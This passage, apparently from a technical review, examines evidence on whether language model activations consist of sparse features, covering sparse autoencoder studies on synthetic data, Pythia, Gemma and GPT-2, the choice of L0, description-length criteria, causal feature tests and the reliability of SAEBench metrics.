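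They first tested the measures on synthetic data with 256 dimensions and 1,024 true features. Both measures tracked the true sparsity up to about 20 and then levelled off. Both also separated sparse data from three kinds of data that sparse features do not describe well: Gaussian vectors, vectors with random directions and occasionally enormous lengths, and vectors whose entries all had the same absolute value but random signs. L0, which counts nonzero coefficients, did not reliably separate the vectors with occasionally enormous lengths from sparse data, so it was a worse test of sparsity than the measures that used coefficient sizes.

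Deng and colleagues then applied the second measure to the token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) of BERT, TinyStories and GPT models. All the embeddings looked much sparser than Gaussian data. In four BERT models, the activations were sparsest at the first and last layers.

The real embeddings were compared only with a standard Gaussian, which varies equally in every direction, so the result shows that they differ from that Gaussian but not that they are sparse. Gaussian data confined to ten directions would also look sparse in this comparison, because each vector would need at most ten features, even though the data is not sparse within those directions. A Gaussian with the same covariance as the embeddings would have been a stricter control. Even if the embeddings looked no sparser than that control, they could still be made of sparse features, because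 a sum of many sparse features looks increasingly Gaussian as the number of features grows.

The network's behaviour gives better evidence for sparsity. Cunningham and colleagues had Pythia-410M complete sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to" with the recipient's name, and made a second version of each sentence with a different name. They replaced feature coefficients from the first version with those from the second until the model's predictions matched those for the second. Sparse dictionaries needed fewer replacements than principal components or a dictionary trained without the L1 penalty. On this task, sparse features came closer to the units that the model's behaviour depended on.

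Sparse features also scored higher for interpretability than principal components, random directions and single neurons, but the advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4, the sparse features were only about as interpretable as those from independent component analysis, which looks for directions with strongly non-Gaussian coefficients and needs no overcomplete dictionary. In the last layer, they scored little better than any of the alternatives.

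Cunningham and colleagues interpret the smooth trade-off between sparsity and error, described earlier, as some evidence against a single correct sparse decomposition. If every activation vector were a sum of exactly 20 features, we would expect the error to fall quickly up to an L0 of 20 and slowly after that. But the curve could also be smooth because the number of true features varies between inputs and their strengths range from large to negligible. Autoencoders that are allowed too few features can also smooth out a real bend in the curve by mixing features together.

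### Features that are active much of the time

Trained autoencoders usually contain some features that are active on a large share of tokens. Researchers have suspected that these are faults of training, and some have added penalties to remove them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* ("latent" is another word for a dictionary feature).

"Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs" (Sun et al., 2025) tests whether dense features, those active on more than 10% of tokens, are a side effect of training. It starts with an autoencoder trained on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removes from the activations the subspace spanned by its dense features, and trains a new autoencoder on what is left. The new autoencoder learned almost no dense features. When the subspace of an equal number of sparser features was removed instead, the new autoencoder still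 learned dense ones. If dense features were a side effect of training, they should have reappeared in both cases, so something in the activations must cause them.

Many dense features came in pairs that pointed in nearly opposite directions. A ReLU autoencoder needs such a pair to represent one direction whose coefficient can be positive or negative. Each pair probably represents a single signed direction that the network uses nearly all the time.

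Some dense features had identifiable roles. In early layers, several tracked how far the current token was from the start of its sentence or paragraph, which could plausibly be useful on every token. In the last layers, others promoted next tokens beginning with a particular letter or affected how uncertain the model's predictions were. Removing one of the uncertainty-related directions changed the uncertainty much more than removing randomly chosen directions did.

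Dense features are few, but they make up a noticeable part of L0. At layer 25, 21 dense features promoted an initial letter. These were 20% of all the dense features, so there were about 105 in total. Each was active on at least 10% of tokens, so together they added ten or more active features to the average token.

Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse ones. They also warn that dense features may span the right subspace without matching the network's own directions. If features are nearly always active together, combinations of them can replace the individual features with little effect on reconstruction. The evidence suggests that there are a few dense directions and many sparser ones, and neither a uniform L1 penalty nor a fixed k suits that mixture well.

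### Sparse features in random networks

Even when activations are truly sparse, the network may not have learned that sparsity. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. In one version, they replaced every weight with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance as the original weights. In another, they kept the trained token embeddings and randomised everything else. A third version was the model before any training. The autoencoders had 64 times as many features as the activations had dimensions, with k = 32.

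A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder and used the descriptions to judge which tokens activated each feature. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained one, and reconstruction quality was similar. The gap was wider for the smallest models. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise. The scores then fell almost to chance, and reconstructions were often much worse.

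The control suggests that the readable features depend on each token having a consistent embedding. Text is already sparse in that each position holds one token out of tens of thousands. A random network may preserve this sparsity. It may also add to it, since when Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian inputs through a small random network, an L1 autoencoder could represent the outputs almost as sparsely as those for truly sparse inputs.

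Heap and colleagues did find one difference between the trained and random models, in how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. In the trained models, it spread over more tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models, features tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens. Autoencoders may therefore still find learned features, but good reconstruction with 32 active features and readable descriptions are not enough to show that the features were learned. This applies to ARD as much as to L1, because a better sparse solver would presumably also find the sparse structure of a random network.

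### When L0 is too low

Even if the true features are sparse, the sparsest code is not necessarily the right one. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained BatchTopK autoencoders on synthetic activations with 50 orthogonal features in 100 dimensions. The features' activations were correlated, and on average 11 features were active at once. The autoencoder learned the true features when L0 was set to 11, but when L0 was set to 5, every learned feature mixed a true feature with positive amounts of the features that tended to occur with it and negative amounts of those that tended not to.

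The mixtures reduce the autoencoder's error because they let one coefficient stand in for several features, as in the earlier example of base64 text. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one built from the true features. On a plot of error against sparsity, the correct dictionary would therefore look worse than a wrong one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that, below the true L0, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error, so training moves away from it whatever its starting point.

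Setting L0 too high also produced mixed features, but many of the learned features were still correct. An autoencoder whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 found the true features, while one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 never fully recovered.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) studied features that were known to be sparse. A small network compressed 32 features into 8 dimensions and represented 22 of them well. Each feature was present on 5% of inputs, so an input had fewer than two on average. Bal trained autoencoders with 128 features and counted how many of the 22 had a dictionary column pointing along nearly the same line.

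| Method | Average L0 | Reconstruction error | True features matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| TopK, k = 6 | 6.0 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| L1, weakest penalty | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| L1, strongest penalty | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |

Every autoencoder here used more features than were present, and the sparser ones recovered far more of the true features despite reconstructing less accurately, as expected if the argument for sparsity is right. Together, the two studies suggest that increasing sparsity helps until an autoencoder uses only as many features as are present, that going further does harm, and that reconstruction error does not indicate where that point is.

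For language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose checking L0 by measuring how similar the dictionary's columns are. When L0 is wrong, columns mix features and have some of the same features in common, so the average absolute cosine between columns should rise. In the synthetic data, it was lowest at an L0 of exactly 11. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, with 32,768 features, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used a few of the features were also most accurate near 200. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100.

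The figure of 200 is uncertain. On one Gemma layer the curve was nearly flat over a wide range above 200, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure more for ruling out values that are too low than for finding the best one. The reasoning also assumes that the true features are nearly orthogonal. If related concepts have similar directions in the network, a correct dictionary would have similar columns.

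An L0 of 200 would still be sparse, at under 1% of the dictionary, but it would affect the choice between L1 and ARD. A dictionary of 32,768 features in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions has a coherence of at least 0.02, so the simplest classical guarantee for L1 covers at most 25 active features. With a known dictionary and no noise, ARD's global minimum is the sparsest exact fit for up to 1,152 active features, so the corresponding guarantee for ARD would still apply at 200. Neither guarantee covers a learned dictionary, and the lower counts that VAEase reached on Pythia activations don't by themselves show that its features are better.

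### Choosing sparsity by marginal likelihood

In principle, the marginal likelihood can show whether features are sparse, but the version ARD uses can't. Shared-variance ARD can't distinguish the two kinds of feature in the opening calculation, and per-input ARD doesn't specify how often a feature is active.

A spike-and-slab prior can distinguish sparse features from dense ones because it learns one activation frequency for each feature. Suppose a feature is active on a tenth of inputs with a standard deviation of 9.5 noise units, and the dictionary is known and orthogonal. By an original calculation, the spike-and-slab model's average log likelihood per input exceeds the best Gaussian's by at least 0.6. The odds in favour of sparsity therefore grow by a geometric mean factor of at least 1.8 per input, and a few hundred inputs would settle the question. For a feature that is always active,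 the learned frequency would approach 1.

The result of this test depends on the shape of the slab. If a feature is always active but usually weak and occasionally very strong, a spike and a slab would fit it better than one Gaussian, and the test would wrongly classify it as sparse. With an overcomplete dictionary, the average also covers every possible set of active features, so it has to be approximated. And if the dictionary is learned at the same time, training may find other directions in which the data happen to look sparser.

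### Description length and feature splitting

Description length is a related criterion. It counts the bits needed to transmit the activation vectors, and an ideal code for a probabilistic model uses a number of bits equal to the negative base-2 logarithm of the marginal likelihood, apart from a constant set by the precision. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, give a simple bound for a sparse autoencoder. Each active feature costs B bits for its coefficient and log₂ m bits to identify it among the m features, so one activation vector takes about

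L0 × (B + log₂ m)

bits. A public autoencoder for GPT-2 with an L0 of 65 and 25,000 features needs 1,405 bits per token at B = 7. Sending the 768 entries of the activation vector directly at the same precision takes 5,376.

The comparison favours the autoencoder, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, because its reconstruction loses 7% of the variance while the direct code loses none. Allowing this loss makes a large difference to the code length. A standard result in information theory shows that an ideal dense code allowed to lose 7% of the variance needs at most ½ log₂(1/0.07) bits per dimension, or about 1,473 bits in total. This is close to the autoencoder's 1,405 bits and assumes no sparsity. The 1,405 bits are also an upper bound that a better code could lower, so these figures do not settle whether GPT-2's features are sparse.

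The criterion is more useful for showing how much a wide dictionary lengthens the description. The extreme case is the dictionary described earlier, which has a separate feature for every activation vector and an L0 of 1. With one feature for each possible sequence of 128 GPT-2 tokens, the formula gives about 2,006 bits, nearly all of them for identifying the feature. (The paper's figure is 13,993, which does not follow from its formula.) Description length ranks this useless dictionary behind the ordinary autoencoder, although it would rank first by L0 alone.

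Feature splitting is a milder form of the same thing. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two true features, A and B, that are either present or absent. A dictionary can hold A and B, or three features that never occur together: A alone, B alone, and both. The table gives the results of their formulas for features that are each present on 10% of inputs.

| | Dictionary of A and B | Split dictionary |
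|---|---|---|
| Independent features: average L0 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Independent features: bits per input | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| B present on 80% of inputs with A: average L0 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| B present on 80% of inputs with A: bits per input | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Splitting always lowers L0, but it lowers the description length only if the features occur together often enough. Minimizing description length therefore avoids some of the splitting that minimizing L0 produces. When two features are strongly correlated, however, the split dictionary still has the shorter description, regardless of which features the network uses.

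L1 has a similar bias when one feature has several dimensions. Researchers have found circular arrangements in language models for concepts such as days of the week. If points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, two perpendicular columns and their opposites represent them with coefficients that add up to 1.27 on average. With many columns around the circle, the sum falls almost to 1. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that L1 favours such extra directions even when a suitable basis is available. It also shows that splitting the feature is unavoidable when fewer features may be active than the feature has dimensions and the error has to be low. It proposes applying the sparsity constraint to groups of columns, so that a whole subspace counts as one unit.

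Ayonrinde and colleagues tested their criterion on handwritten digits by comparing autoencoders of different widths that had the same error. The densest autoencoder's features looked like small fragments, and the sparsest's looked like whole digits. The features of the autoencoder with the shortest description looked like pen strokes, which is a sensible way to break up a digit. But the method needs autoencoders with nearly equal errors, and at a fixed width a lower L0 normally means a higher error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that the method therefore can't choose L0 for a dictionary of a given width.

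### Agreement between training runs

If a method finds the network's own features, it should find them again when trained from different random weights. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports that Paulo and Belrose found only about 30% of features were shared between autoencoders that differed only in random seed. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats each feature as a discovery about the network.

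Low agreement between runs has more than one explanation, though. If the network has far more true features than the dictionary has columns, two runs could each find a different set of true ones. High agreement would not prove much either. Principal component analysis gives the same directions on every run as long as their variances differ, and those directions can all be wrong. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic data, setting L0 too low mixed features according to their correlations, so different seeds would probably produce similar mixtures. Lamsiyah and colleagues also caution that finding a feature in several dictionaries does not validate its meaning.

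Agreement between random seeds would be most useful for testing the optimisation of ARD and L1. Normally only ARD's solution depends on the starting point when the dictionary is known. Both solutions can vary if the dictionary is learned, and there appears to be no published comparison of which varies more.

### Causal tests

Researchers can also change a feature and observe what the network does. This method does not assume that features are sparse, so it works equally well for dense ones, as in Sun and colleagues' experiments on prediction uncertainty.

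Bal's experiments show that a dictionary feature can match a true feature's direction and still fail to detect it. For each of the 22 well-represented features, Bal removed the best-matching dictionary feature and checked whether this had any effect. In a poorly trained autoencoder, removal had no effect for 17 of the 22, because the matching feature was never active when the true feature was present. In a well-trained one, removal had no effect for 2. Some of these failures came from true features that pointed in opposite directions. The matching test ignored sign, so a dictionary column for one feature also counted as a match for its opposite. Adding or subtracting that column could still steer the network, but its coefficient could not be used to detect the opposite feature.

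The same test on a public autoencoder for GPT-2 Small used 83 concepts that Bal wrote by hand. Only seven had a matching feature, and one of the seven had no effect. Seven matches are too few to estimate a rate for language models, but the result shows that the problem also occurs outside toy networks.

Even when editing a feature changes the output, the model may not normally use that feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a direction with two parts. One correlated with a concept but did not affect the output, and the other affected the output but was normally inactive. Editing along this direction changed the model's answer by a route that the model had not been using. Conversely, removing a feature that the model does use may change nothing if another part of the network carries the same information. Lamsiyah and colleagues also recommend adding the autoencoder's reconstruction error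 back after each edit, so that the measured effect comes from the edit alone. This matters when comparing ARD and L1 because the two would leave different errors.

### How reliable the benchmarks are

Researchers often use *SAEBench*, the collection of tests mentioned earlier, to compare autoencoders. To audit six of these tests, Chanin ran each one five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds, and tracked the scores of autoencoders as they trained on Gemma 2 2B. Chanin also trained 35 autoencoders on synthetic activations with 16,384 known features and checked whether those with higher scores recovered the features better.

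Two tests failed badly, and Chanin recommends using neither. Spurious correlation removal measures how much of a classifier's bias disappears when researchers delete the features most associated with that bias. In the synthetic data, a perfect autoencoder scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones on this test. With 500 features deleted instead of the usual ten, the scores had a rank correlation of −0.64 with recovery of the true dictionary, so better autoencoders tended to score worse. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether deleting features damages one classifier and spares related ones. At the usual setting, its correlation with recovery of the dictionary was about zero. With 500 features deleted, scores on both tests fell as training went on.

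The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing, which classifies texts from 113 data sets using only a few features. With one feature per task, a difference of 0.004 in accuracy was larger than the noise from repeating the test. BeFOND beat the best TopK-type autoencoder by 0.015 on what appears to be the same kind of test, so by that standard its lead is more than measurement noise. But the 0.004 threshold doesn't include the variation from retraining the same autoencoder.

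That variation was large when the autoencoders were similar. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 metrics showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than the noise, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best with each seed. If ARD changed an autoencoder's features only slightly, most of these tests would probably fail to detect the difference or rank the wrong method higher.

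Even sparse probing is better at detecting an L0 that is too low than one that is too high. Its classifiers learn their own thresholds, so a feature that is active too often lowers the score only slightly. In the synthetic data, probing scores followed the match between learned and true directions, which stayed high as L0 rose. They were less closely related to how accurately the features were active on the right inputs, which declined past a certain L0 in most designs. The synthetic features were also sparse by construction, so the audit can't show how any of these tests would perform on a network whose features are mostly dense.
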